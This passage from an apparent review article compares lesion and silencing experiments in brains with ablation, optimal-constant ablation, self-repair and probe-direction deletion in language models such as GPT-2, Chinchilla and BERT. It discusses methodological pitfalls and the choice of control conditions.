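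Seghier and Price think researchers can sometimes establish necessity, for example when the relation between lesion and symptom is the same over time and across individuals. But they ask whether a region is still "necessary" if symptoms last only until other circuits adapt, and they prefer the word "critical". Much of this disagreement disappears if a claim of necessity specifies when it holds. Nif is necessary for normal song in the first hours after its loss, but not a few days later.

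A lesion can also cut nerve fibres that pass through the damaged tissue and connect other areas. *A robust role for motor cortex* describes how this led researchers to use toxins that kill the cell bodies in an area but spare these "fibers of passage". In a transformer, zeroing the residual stream after a layer is like cutting everything, including the fibres of passage, while zeroing only the layer's own output is closer to using the toxin. None of these methods spares a relay whose cell bodies or attention heads are in the target area.

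The choice of task can mislead experimenters as well. Slonina and colleagues describe experiments in which animals had to distinguish tones that rise in pitch from tones that fall. Without auditory cortex, the animals did very badly when both kinds of tone covered the same range of frequencies. They did only slightly worse than normal when the ranges partly differed, because the first or last frequency was enough to identify the tone. An experimenter who used only the easier version would underestimate what auditory cortex does.

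### Silencing mouse visual cortex briefly, then for whole sessions

In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to separate the two roles even when animals can practise. They studied the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice. The mice learned to lick a spout for water when they saw a striped patch on a screen. The researchers varied the patch's contrast and measured each mouse's detection threshold, roughly the contrast at which it noticed the patch half the time.

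Permanent lesions gave an ambiguous result. Seven mice lost V1 on one side and were much worse at the task the next day. They improved over the following week but did not fully recover. To control for the effects of surgery, the researchers removed primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, in other mice, and this had a far smaller effect on the first day. The control group had at most four mice, since only 11 in the study had lesions of either kind. The V1 lesions also led to a large loss of neurons in the visual thalamus, which passes signals from the eyes to V1. The lasting deficit could therefore have come from this damage to the thalamus rather than from the loss of V1 itself.

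For the main experiment, the researchers used a light-sensitive protein that suppresses V1's excitatory neurons under blue light. In recordings from three mice, brief light reduced activity by 83%, and 40 minutes of continuous light reduced it by 76%. Activity returned to normal afterwards. Task sessions lasted 57 minutes on average, so these recordings do not confirm that V1 stayed suppressed to the end of a session.

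Thirteen mice then took part in three blocks of sessions. In the first block, the light came on for a third of the trials, and the mice were much worse at detecting the patch on those trials. In the second, the light stayed on for entire sessions on six consecutive days, with V1 working normally between sessions, and the mice recovered. In the third, the light again came on for only a third of the trials. The deficit returned on the first full day, and by the fourth day it was about as large as in the first block.

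It is unclear how quickly the mice recovered under continuous light. On the first full day, their threshold was not significantly different from their threshold without light according to the main text, but still significantly worse according to the figure legend. According to both, the mice did better on the sixth day than on briefly silenced trials, and not significantly worse than without light. The argument that follows depends only on recovery by the sixth day.

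Brief silencing on its own shows that V1 affects performance, but V1 could be either permissive or instructive. Recovery under sustained silencing shows that mice can do the task with V1 largely suppressed. Another area may have adjusted to the loss of input, as HVC did, or the mice may have learned to use another source of information. Quintana and colleagues compare three accounts, which make different predictions about the return to brief silencing:

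| Account | Brief silencing | Sustained silencing | Brief silencing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 keeps another area in working order, and that area adjusts | Deficit | Recovery | No deficit |
| V1 supplies information, and the mice permanently relearn the task without it | Deficit | Recovery | No deficit |
| V1 is the usual source of information, and the mice use another source only during a long loss | Deficit | Recovery | Deficit |
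| Observed | Deficit | Recovery | Deficit |

Quintana and colleagues found that hit rates in the first fifth of a sustained-silencing session were similar to those at the end of the previous one. This counts against a possible defense of the permissive account, that the other area had readjusted to normal V1 input before the final block began. V1 also worked normally between the sustained-silencing sessions, so if the other area had readjusted each time, the mice should have started every session badly and then improved.

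This is good evidence against slow homeostasis, but an adjustment that takes only a few minutes could have gone undetected, because a fifth of an average session is about 11 minutes. Such a fast adjustment seems unlikely at first exposure, because the mice showed no significant recovery in the second half of a session when the researchers switched from brief to sustained silencing halfway through. The mice could have adjusted faster on later days, though.

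### An optic nerve would also count as instructive

Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive and is the default source of information for this task. Under the original definition, from Otchy and colleagues, an instructive area must contribute something "not otherwise available". If the mice can detect the patch through another route, V1 might not qualify. Quintana and colleagues use a looser definition, in which an instructive area supplies essential information that the brain uses in the computation. V1 can meet this definition even if the mice can fall back on another route.

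An optic nerve, the bundle of fibres that carries signals from an eye to the brain, can also appear instructive. A mouse might see the screen with both eyes but rely on the right one because it has the better view. Blocking the right optic nerve on a third of trials would cause failures on those trials. Blocking it for whole sessions could teach the mouse to use its left eye, and performance would recover. If the experimenter then returned to occasional blocking, the mouse would rely on its right eye again and the deficit would return. These results would make the right optic nerve look instructive, and like the default source of information, even though the mouse does not decide there whether a patch is present.

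The same three results would therefore follow whether V1 worked out if a patch was present or only passed on signals that other areas used to work this out. The design can make a purely permissive role unlikely, but it cannot distinguish a relay from a site of computation. Slonina and colleagues list as an open question which deficits come from losing the processing in auditory cortex and which come from losing it "as a relay station". To show that V1 computes something, researchers would have to compare the signals that enter it with those that leave it.

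The claim that the mice switched to another source is also less certain than the claim that V1 supplies information. About a quarter of V1's activity survived sustained silencing, and Slonina and colleagues warn that other areas may still treat this residual activity as valid input. Perhaps the mice learned to use a weaker signal from V1. Once V1 was working normally on most trials, they would have gone back to relying on a strong signal, and brief silencing would have caused failures again. This explanation fits all three blocks without a second route. The improvement after V1 lesions suggests that a second route exists, but those mice recovered only partly.

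### From brains to frozen weights

Indirect effects also occur in artificial networks. Ablating a layer changes the input to every later layer, which can disrupt the computations those layers perform, as happened in HVC when Nif went silent. Transformers also have permissive sites, because they need some nearly constant signals.

Language models also compensate for lesions, though in a different way. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the songbird result with self-repair after the ablation of attention heads in language models. In both cases, the measured effect depends on how the rest of the system responds. But silencing Nif made it seem more important for song than it is, while self-repair makes an ablated head seem less important.

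Comparing separate and joint lesions can reveal compensation. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity pattern recovered quickly afterwards. When they silenced both hemispheres, the pattern had not recovered by the time the mice had to move. Either hemisphere could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Slonina and colleagues report a similar result in hearing. Silencing two neighbouring auditory areas together caused deficits in locating sounds that silencing either one alone did not. The joint silencing in these experiments corresponds to removing C1 and C2 together in the network with two copies of XOR.

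Recovery over days has no equivalent in a trained network. The weights normally stay fixed during testing, so the network cannot practise the task or gradually adjust its thresholds. If an experimenter ablates a layer and runs the same prompt a thousand times, the thousandth run starts from the same weights as the first. Sustained silencing is therefore no different from repeated brief silencing, and the three-block design cannot work. The experimenter could retrain the network with the layer ablated, but this would test what the network can learn. With enough training, other layers might take over the work of an instructive layer or adapt to the loss of a permissive one, so recovery would not show which kind was ablated.

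In artificial networks, we can test for a permissive role more directly by comparing zero ablation with mean ablation. If only zero ablation destroys the behaviour, the behaviour needed only the constant part of the site's output, as with K. The result depends on which inputs are averaged. For example, a layer whose output indicates only that the prompt is an arithmetic question will look permissive if the average is taken over arithmetic questions, but may look instructive if it is taken over mixed text.

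For sites that do carry varying information, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs and predicting which later quantities should and should not change when it is disturbed. This test would quickly expose the mistake about the Donkey Kong transistor, because a lesion to a part used only for Donkey Kong should leave addition in other programs intact. It would not distinguish C from R in the five-unit network unless the predictions also covered what each unit receives.

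## Lost and false information when GPT-2 components are ablated

If a behaviour fails under mean ablation, it can be unclear whether the later layers lacked information they needed or received false information from the average. GPT-2-small is a useful model for separating these effects. This 2019 language model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP.

Researchers often test GPT-2-small on indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The correct next word is "John", the name that occurs only once, and GPT-2-small predicts it. Comparison prompts are easy to write because an experimenter can swap the names and leave the rest of the sentence alone.

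### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the effect of an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information that the original value carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm the replacement value does by introducing information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the network.

Suppose one head's output indicates which name occurs twice. In the prompt above, that name is "Mary". Without this signal, the model should ideally divide its probability between the two names. But if the experimenter copies the head's output from a version in which John gives the apple, the model may confidently answer "Mary". If the experimenter instead copies it from a prompt about Alice and Bob, the head's output indicates that Alice occurs twice, while other components indicate that the only names are Mary and John. This combination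 never occurred in training, so the later layers may respond to it unpredictably.

Li and Janson illustrate the difference between lost and false information with a classifier that has two possible inputs, two labels and one component that fully determines the answer. They measure damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the ablated model gives the same probabilities as the intact one and grows as they differ more. If the component's information disappears and the classifier gives each label 50%, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead has the value it would have for the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

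Spoofing differs from producing an off-distribution activation. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one neuron, so nearly every intervention on a single component creates a state the network would never reach on its own. Many of these states are harmless because later layers respond as they would have to the original value. Conversely, a replacement can give later layers false information while leaving the model in an ordinary state, such as the one it would be in if John had given the apple.

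### Finding the least harmful constant

Replacing a component's output with a value that is independent of the input deletes all the information the output carried about that input. Zero and mean ablation both do this, and so does resampling if the experimenter draws the other prompt at random. Since all three delete the same information, any difference between their effects must come from what they introduce. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least damage, and treat that damage as the best available estimate of the damage caused by deletion alone.

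Let D be the KL divergence between the intact and the ablated output. If the experimenter always sets activation h to the same value v, the average loss over the task's prompts is

ℓ(v) = E_x [ D( f(x), f(x | do(h = v)) ) ].

Optimal ablation uses the value that minimizes this loss:

v* = arg min_v ℓ(v).

The intact model has a loss of 0 because it matches itself exactly, so ℓ(v*) is the whole lesion effect under optimal ablation.

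No other input-independent replacement can have a smaller loss, and the proof is short. The loss is ℓ(0) for zero ablation and ℓ(mean) for mean ablation, and neither can be below the minimum. Resampling uses a random value V. Since V is independent of x, knowing that V = v does not change which inputs are likely, and the expected loss for that draw is ℓ(v). Averaging over the draws gives

E_V [ ℓ(V) ] ≥ ℓ(v*),

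because every value in the average is at least ℓ(v*). The same argument covers any other replacement that is independent of the input. It does not cover adding noise to the original activation, because the result still depends on the input.

There is no general formula for v*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, with a separate constant for each token position. If gradient descent does not reach the true minimum, the measured loss is somewhat too high.

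In the five-unit network, replacing K with its best constant, 1, leaves accuracy at 100%. K carries no information about the input, so the 50-point drop under zero ablation is entirely what Li and Janson call spoofing. If any constant replaces A, the output can depend only on x2, so accuracy stays at 50%.

### Ablating 156 heads and MLPs

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2-small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs separately on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% of the loss that zero ablation caused.

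They also compared these methods with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with the output it gives when the names in the sentence are changed to random others. This replacement depends on the input and keeps information about the sentence's template, so it creates fewer conflicts with the rest of the network. Li and Janson consider it perhaps the best earlier measure of deletion. The last column below shows how closely each method's ranking of the 156 components agrees with the counterfactual ranking.

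| Replacement | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled from another IOI prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

Li and Janson attribute about two-thirds of the typical mean-ablation effect, and nearly nine-tenths of the typical zero-ablation effect, to spoofing, the false information that ablation introduces. Resampling did worse than mean ablation, probably because an activation from one prompt points strongly to the wrong name, while an average over many prompts points only weakly to any name.

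The excess is called spoofing because the optimal constant carries no more information about the input than zero or the mean does, yet the model does better with it. This reasoning holds as long as the optimal constant merely avoids doing harm. But gradient descent selects the constant only to lower the loss, so it might also cause later layers to compensate for the missing component. The excess would then include help from the optimal constant as well as harm from zero or the mean. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, but they think this is unlikely for complex tasks because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

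The agreement with counterfactual ablation supports the optimal-constant method, but counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard because a random new name can also mislead the model. For the median component, counterfactual ablation did slightly more damage than the optimal constant even though it kept more information about the prompt.

The choice of replacement also affects how good a circuit looks. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits with 1,000 connections and replaced the inputs to all other connections. The best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resampling. They also evaluated the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, this manual circuit looked close to the best possible, since the best automatically found circuit of the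 same size had only 29% less loss. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had 84 to 85% less loss than the manual one.

### Deletion does not show where information formed

Even a perfect measurement of the effect of deletion would show only that the model depends on information passing through a site. In the five-unit network, setting C to v also sets R to v, so ℓ(v) is the same function for both units. Optimal ablation therefore gives both the same constant and the same loss.

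The same problem probably arises in the IOI task. "John" appears near the start of the prompt, and the model must predict it at the end, so attention must carry information about the name between those positions. Deleting a head that does this will have a large effect. But an earlier layer may have selected John over Mary, with the head only relaying the result. Optimal ablation better estimates how much the model depends on the head, but the estimate would be just as high if the head were only a relay.

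### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

An ablation can also make an important component seem unnecessary if backup heads take over its function. Wang and colleagues, who worked out the IOI circuit by hand in 2022, found such heads in GPT-2-small. They suspected that the heads resulted from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, to measure the direct and total effects of every attention and MLP layer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with all later layers held at their normal outputs. The total effect is the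 change in that logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

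Some of the recovery came from late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the leading token in this model but lower it less when the attention layer that promotes the token is missing. At middle layers, this change and the response of other attention layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a middle layer directly added 2 to the logit, ablating it would lower the final logit by only about 0.6. Earlier layers, by contrast, had large total effects and almost no direct effect, because they influence the answer through later layers.

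The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a straight-line fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. The 92% measures how closely the two quantities moved together, not how much of the loss the model made up. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLPs suppressing the leading token less, so no backup had taken over.

McGrath and colleagues' result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout. They say this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout may still have encouraged self-repair in GPT-2. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so reward a model for compensating.

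The Hydra effect also weakens Li and Janson's argument that dormant mechanisms are unlikely because they waste capacity. McGrath and colleagues found a mechanism that looks wasteful because it protects the model against damage that never occurs in normal use. Optimal ablation could make the problem worse by selecting a constant that activates backups especially well. A small loss under optimal ablation can therefore mean either that the model hardly uses a component or that the rest of the network can easily replace it.

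Measuring the direct effect avoids this problem because it keeps later layers from responding to the ablation, but it does not show where the network computes the answer either. A head that copies the answer into the final residual stream has a large direct effect, while the component that computed the answer may have none.

### Small drops without self-repair

A component can look dispensable even if no other component responds to its loss. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (July 2026) proves this with an example that needs only two components. The sign of their summed outputs determines the answer. Each component outputs −0.5 on the recipient prompt, for a total of −1, and 1 on the donor prompt. Zeroing one component in the recipient run leaves −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Patching in that component's donor output instead gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5,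 so the answer flips.

The other component's output is −0.5 throughout. An experimenter who saw only the ablations might attribute the answer's unchanged sign to self-repair, when the remaining component was enough to keep the answer on the same side of zero. To establish self-repair, researchers have to compare the outputs of later components before and after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did.

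In a real transformer, ablating a head usually changes something downstream, if only because the MLP in the same layer reads what the head wrote. Let r be the residual stream after attention, η the head's contribution to it, and g(r) the MLP's output. Removing the head changes the MLP's output by

g(r − η) − g(r).

The paper reports measurements of this interaction for 39 ablations in small transformers trained on an artificial task. A model that adds up separate contributions predicted the result less accurately when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A clear threshold seemed to separate predictable from unpredictable cases in the first 14 ablations, but it disappeared in the other 25. The paper also cites Gong and colleagues, who found in nine language models that backup components activated by an ablation distort estimates of other components' importance.

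### Circuits that damage every task

A component can also be necessary for IOI only because every task needs it, like the transistors whose loss stopped all three games in the microprocessor experiment. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for such components in five models, each with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: IOI, two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

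For each task they took 1,000 prompts and used gradients to estimate how much patching each component would affect the answer. They kept the top 10% of components for each prompt. The task's circuit consists of the components that made this list for at least half of the prompts. They then zeroed the circuit and calculated its necessity:

necessity = (accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / intact accuracy.

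The control is a random set of other components with the same size and mix of types as the circuit. A necessity of 0 means that removing the circuit does no more damage than removing the control. The necessity score of Barez and colleagues instead counts the whole drop.

Their second measure, the specificity gap, is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits. A gap near 0 means that ablating another task's circuit lowers the task's accuracy about as much, on average, as ablating its own.

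They calculated both measures for circuits made of heads and whole MLPs, and for circuits made of individual MLP neurons. They scored components with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, which calculate the gradients differently. In the table, consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, for the median combination of model and task. The other figures are means.

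| Units in the circuit | Scoring method | Necessity | Specificity gap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLPs | Relevance patching | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

The circuits of heads and MLPs found with EAP-IG passed the necessity test, but removing one task's circuit harmed the other tasks almost as much as removing their own. The circuits shared many components. In one Llama model, 17 belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLPs. The circuits also depended heavily on the scoring method, since the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less on average than the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

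Neuron circuits were much more specific, but they still affected other tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a task's own neuron circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55 to 72% of the accuracy on the colour and science questions. When another task's circuit was removed, these tasks lost 26 to 31% of their accuracy. The neuron circuits were also so inconsistent that they covered only a small part of what mattered on any one prompt.

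This inconsistency can affect a necessity test, as it does for IOI. Li and Subramani also tried circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into many features, few of them active at once. Ablating the 256 features that most often mattered for IOI in Gemma-2-2B left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features selecting the name vary between prompts. This is plausible, but each prompt has roughly 1,000 to 3,000 top features, so part of the difference may come from ablating far more features.

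A component with low specificity may still be where a computation happens, just as a microprocessor's adder performs addition for every program. High specificity doesn't settle the question either. Among heads and MLPs, only the components that belonged solely to the addition circuit were clearly specific. Removing them eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, but they could still be relaying information rather than doing the addition.

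### How zero and mean ablation can agree

Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 across 180 combinations of model, task and ablated circuit.

This is compatible with Li and Janson's finding that zero ablation does much more damage than mean ablation, because a correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If mean ablation caused drops of 5, 10 and 20 points and zero ablation caused drops three times as large, of 15, 30 and 60 points, the correlation would be exactly 1.

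In Li and Subramani's study, the sizes were also similar, with the EAP-IG circuits having an average necessity of 0.56 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation. The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the contrast. Li and Subramani typically removed dozens of components at once and measured accuracy, which cannot fall below zero. Once removing a circuit has eliminated most correct answers, a more harmful replacement can lower accuracy only a little further. Li and Janson removed one component at a time and measured KL divergence, which reflects changes in probability too small to alter the answer and keeps growing as the model assigns more probability to a wrong one.

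## Deleting the direction a probe finds

Ablating a head or a layer deletes everything it writes, so the drop in accuracy does not show which information the model missed. To study one quantity at a time, such as a word's part of speech, researchers often train a linear probe to read it from the activations, delete the direction the probe uses, and let the model continue. Barez and colleagues describe this procedure in their survey under the name amnesic probing. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

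h′ = h − (h·w)w.

The product h·w measures how far h extends along w. After the subtraction, h′·w is 0 for every input, so the probe's output is the same for all of them. This is zero ablation of a direction instead of a component, and it too can introduce false information as well as delete the true value.

Researchers usually take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model needs the quantity, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. In both cases, they assume that deleting the direction deleted the quantity.

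### Two copies of one value

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-coordinate example where this assumption fails. Let y be 0 or 1, and suppose a layer stores it twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe uses only the first coordinate, then w = (1, 0) and the deletion leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate.

When two coordinates each hold a copy of y, deleting the first still leaves y in the activations. Task accuracy collapses if the rest of the network uses the first coordinate, but does not change if it uses the second.

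A probe that weights both coordinates equally would have w = (1, 1)/√2, which is the direction from the average activation for y = 0 to the average for y = 1. Deleting that direction gives h′ = (0, 0), which removes both copies. A trained probe may learn a different direction, for example because the first coordinate is less noisy than the second.

### Training a second probe

Jiang tested the assumption in small networks trained on three tasks that require the network to update a value after every token. In Parity, the value is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In S3, it is the order of three objects after a series of swaps and rotations. In Dyck, it is the number of brackets currently open.

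The networks had four layers and 128-dimensional activations. The five architectures were a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) and two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU). All except the transformer carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Jiang trained each architecture on each task from four random seeds, for a total of 60 networks.

After deleting a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. For the transformer on Dyck, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion. For Mamba on Parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. A probe for several classes uses several directions, but accuracy still recovered when Jiang deleted all of them and trained a new probe.

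Deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third on Dyck and by at most 4.9% on Parity and S3. The sizes are uncertain, because an appendix gives drops of 64 to 69% on Dyck and 19 to 32% on Parity. Both the bracket count and the parity could still be decoded after the deletion, which undermines the usual interpretation that the networks need the bracket count but not the parity.

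Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a small one shows whether a network needs the quantity. That seems too strict for large drops. Deleting random directions with about the same variance did almost no damage, so later computation uses something along the probe's direction, and the bracket count is the obvious candidate. The direction is necessary in that network, even though the network has other copies of the count.

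A drop of zero is much weaker evidence. Jiang also fine-tuned a pretrained 24-layer Mamba on Parity and found that deleting the probe's direction did no notable damage at any layer. Yet copying the clean activation at the second-to-last layer into a corrupted run recovered 97.5% of the logit gap. The probe's direction in the last layer carried no more variance than a random one, so deleting it removed little.

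### Deleting until no linear probe works

One repair is to keep deleting. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had already done this in *Amnesic Probing*, with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Jiang's version has six steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the quantity.
2. Project the probe's direction out of the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and project out its direction as well.
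4. Repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.
5. Delete all the collected directions while the model runs, and measure its accuracy on the task.
6. Delete an equal number of random directions instead, and compare.

If the collected directions w₁ to w_k are perpendicular and have length 1, step 5 replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·w₁)w₁ − … − (h·w_k)w_k.

In the two-coordinate example, INLP would delete both coordinates and then stop. Jiang reports the damage as a relative drop, (clean − ablated) / (clean − chance), so a value of 1 means the ablated model performs at chance.

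Deleting the whole subspace reversed the result for Parity and S3. In nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, it caused a relative drop of 0.78 to 0.98, while deleting random subspaces of the same size caused a drop of at most 0.04. The exception was Mamba on Parity, where the drop averaged 0.46 and varied widely between seeds. In one of its seeds, INLP brought the probe down to chance after removing 23 directions, but the network still solved the task. This was the last layer, so little computation remained that could have decoded a hidden form of the parity. The probe may instead have missed a faint signal.

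The Dyck results show why the random comparison matters. INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in every network, and the probe still performed above chance. Deleting 100 random directions out of 128 was enough to cause a drop of 0.59 in the transformer. The comparison is fairer at 32 directions, where deleting the probe's subspace caused a drop of 0.83 and deleting a random one caused a drop of 0.04. But deleting 32 directions leaves some information about the bracket count.

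Jiang then repeated the test on two larger pretrained models after fine-tuning them. On Parity, deleting up to 256 of 768 directions reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, while deleting random subspaces reduced it by less than 0.03. These figures are averages over four seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. Deletion was incomplete, since only 4 of the 16 fine-tuned models in the experiment, including those for Dyck, reached chance within the 256-direction limit. On Dyck, deleting a random subspace reduced Pythia's relative accuracy by 0.42.

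### What a linear method cannot delete

INLP removes only what a linear probe can find. In the five-unit network, A and B together determine the XOR, but neither correlates with it. A logistic regression trained on A and B would predict the XOR no better than chance, so INLP would stop without deleting anything, and C would still compute the XOR.

Nonlinear deletion has not solved the problem. Jiang cites an attempt that blocked one kind of nonlinear probe but not another. A small drop after INLP can therefore mean that the model doesn't need the quantity, or that it uses the quantity in a form INLP cannot find.

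### Deleting too much

INLP can also make a quantity seem more important than it is by deleting unrelated information. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to delete grammatical properties from the final layer of BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words, and measured how well BERT still predicted words. In this test BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before the deletion was 94%.

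Deleting coarse part of speech (12 classes, such as noun and verb) lowered the network's accuracy to 62%, compared with 90% after deleting the same number of random directions. A probe could also read where phrases begin and end with 83 to 85% accuracy, but deleting this information did not lower the network's accuracy. Across six properties, how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much deleting it lowered the network's accuracy.

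Elazar and colleagues added a second control to check whether INLP had deleted more than the property. They gave BERT the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output stage. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but reached only 74% for a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, so the deletion had also removed other useful information in that case.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For each class, mean projection deletes the direction from the average activation of all other classes to the average activation of that class. In the two-coordinate example, deleting this direction removed both copies at once. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each deletion.

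| Property deleted | Method | Projections | Accuracy | Accuracy with as many random projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical relation | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Fine part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
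| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random deletion, so its large drops are not evidence that BERT used those properties. Mean projection did more damage than random deletion every time. It also gave a much smaller estimate of how much BERT depends on fine-grained part of speech, a loss of 29 points instead of 80. After some of these deletions, probes did slightly better than always guessing the most common class, so a little of the information may have survived.

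LEACE, a related method that provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results. Such methods could also help with Dyck. Because there are 11 possible bracket counts, mean projection would delete at most 11 of the 128 directions, few enough that deleting a random subspace of the same size should do little harm.

### What the random comparison should match

Equal dimension is only one way to make a control comparable. Each kind of matching rules out a different explanation for the damage:

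| The control has the same | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Number of directions | Deleting that many directions is harmful whatever they carry |
| Size of change to the activation (norm) | Any change of that size is harmful |
| Variance along the direction | Deleting any direction with that much variation is harmful |
| Fitting procedure, with scrambled labels | The procedure finds influential directions whatever the labels are |
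| Effect on unrelated outputs | The edit disrupts the model generally |

Each of these needs more than one random draw. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept a few random directions of a model's representation and deleted the rest. With as few as three directions left, accuracy ranged from the original level to far below it, depending on the draw.

Scaling two directions to length 1 does not ensure that deleting each one changes the activation by the same amount. Projection removes (h·w)w, whose length, |h·w|, depends on the activation h. Eftekharizadeh (2026) measured these lengths in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. The prompts combined a multiple-choice question with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which often led the models to choose that option.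 Eftekharizadeh then deleted the direction that encoded the expert's choice and measured the effect on the start of the explanation.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the deletion had a small but reliable effect, about 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. Deleting random directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations had a smaller effect, even though those edits were about 1.9 times as large. But deleting directions fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of the original effect, with edits of similar size. If the random directions had been the only control, the effect would have looked specific to the expert's choice.

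Scrambled labels are also an imperfect control, because they can produce a direction close to the original. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows this for steering, which adds a direction to the activations instead of deleting one. The original direction was the average difference between paired examples, and each control averaged the same differences after randomly reversing the sign of some of them. If most of the differences lie along roughly the same line, the new average will often lie along it too. In Qwen3-14B, a quarter of the control directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original, where 1 means the same direction. Four of the 320 controls had a larger effect than the original, and all four had a similarity above 0.80.

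A scrambled control can therefore reproduce an effect because it still contains much of the target direction. This could account for part of the 61 to 76% that Eftekharizadeh reports, although that study scrambled the labels differently.

Luo and colleagues also argue for matching the effect on unrelated outputs instead of the norm. For a small step of strength c along direction v, the KL divergence on unrelated prompts is approximately

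κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the model's output responds to small steps in each direction. Two steps of equal length can have very different values of κ if later layers largely ignore one of the directions. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted c for each direction until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11. None of 320 random directions then matched the original's effect. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to any given target, so this is an easy test to pass.

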